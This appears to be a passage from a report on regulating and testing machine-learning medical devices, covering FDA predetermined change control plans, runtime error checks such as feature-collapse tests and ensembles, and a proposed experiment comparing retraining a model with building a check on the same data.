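A manufacturer that retrains its model has to show that the new version is still safe and effective. In the US, it may also have to make a new submission to the FDA. To reduce the need for new submissions, the manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which is part of the original application and which the FDA reviews along with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can then make each change in the plan without another submission.

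A predetermined change control plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. According to the National Law Review, the method covers data management, retraining, performance tests and update procedures. An earlier version of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), includes example plans for skin-lesion software and for software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, point out that some changes will still require a new submission.

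With such a plan, a manufacturer submits fewer applications but still has to test each change. A manufacturer that expects to retrain its model could include a new test of the check, and a rule for resetting its threshold, in the same plan. A hospital that has added its own monitor to a finished product is in a weaker position, because it has to measure the monitor's catch rate again whenever the manufacturer updates the product under its plan, and it can only do so if it knows about the update.

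### A framework that combines both

In the ETH Zürich master's thesis *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) proposes basing certification on both inherently safe design and the detection of errors while the system runs. The worked example is a camera system that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway.

Valentin wants a network designed so that its internal values correspond to quantities people can name. One value should represent the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway's centre, and another the direction it points. Neither should depend on the time of day or the particular runway. An engineer can test this by fitting a linear formula to each known quantity and confirming that only one internal value predicts it. Ordinary networks spread such information over a huge number of values, so it is hard to tell whether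 they have learned the right relationship.

For error detection, the framework covers uncertainty estimates, out-of-distribution inputs, deliberately altered images and "feature collapse", in which the network gives different inputs nearly the same internal values. A check that uses those values can then fail to flag an unfamiliar image. To test for feature collapse, the engineer leaves part of the data out of training and confirms that the network still represents it differently from the rest. The thesis also proposes a model that combines these ideas, with an ensemble whose members are deliberately made different from one another. This is a sensible response to Knight and Leveson's finding that separate development alone did not produce enough variety.

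Valentin uses "inherently safe design" more loosely than ISO 14971, where the term means a design that removes the hazard. The thesis argues that a network of this kind is less prone to common failures. The approach suits some medical tasks better than others. The volume of a heart chamber is measurable and should not depend on the make of the scanner, so an engineer could run similar tests on a network that outlines the heart. It is harder to say which few quantities should determine whether a mole is malignant.

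### Spending the same budget on both

None of the studies described so far compares adding a check with improving the model using the same labelled data or computing time for each. The RadFlag figures come closest, but nobody equalised the resources used for the two options.

A fair experiment could start with one model and 10,000 newly labelled scans. One team would use all the scans to retrain the model, another would use them to build a check, and a third would split them between the two tasks. The researchers would then compare the errors that remain when each system sends the same number of cases to clinicians. They would need to count the clinicians' own mistakes among those errors.

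Some of the data has to be used for measurement in any case. If a check catches 80 of 100 errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 72% and 88%. Measuring it this precisely takes more labelled scans when the model is better, because errors are rarer. Finding 100 errors takes about 2,000 labelled scans if the model is wrong on 5% of them, and 10,000 if it is wrong on 1%.

There is only limited evidence on how to divide the remaining data. EMM gained little from training on more than about 10,000 scans, so a developer with many more might do better to use the rest for the detector. For outlines, an ensemble partly avoids the choice between improving the model and adding a check, because the same computing time can do both.

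For classifiers, the simplest check available is a threshold on the softmax maximum. A developer considering a purpose-built check should therefore compare it with a retrained model that already has this threshold, rather than one with no check.
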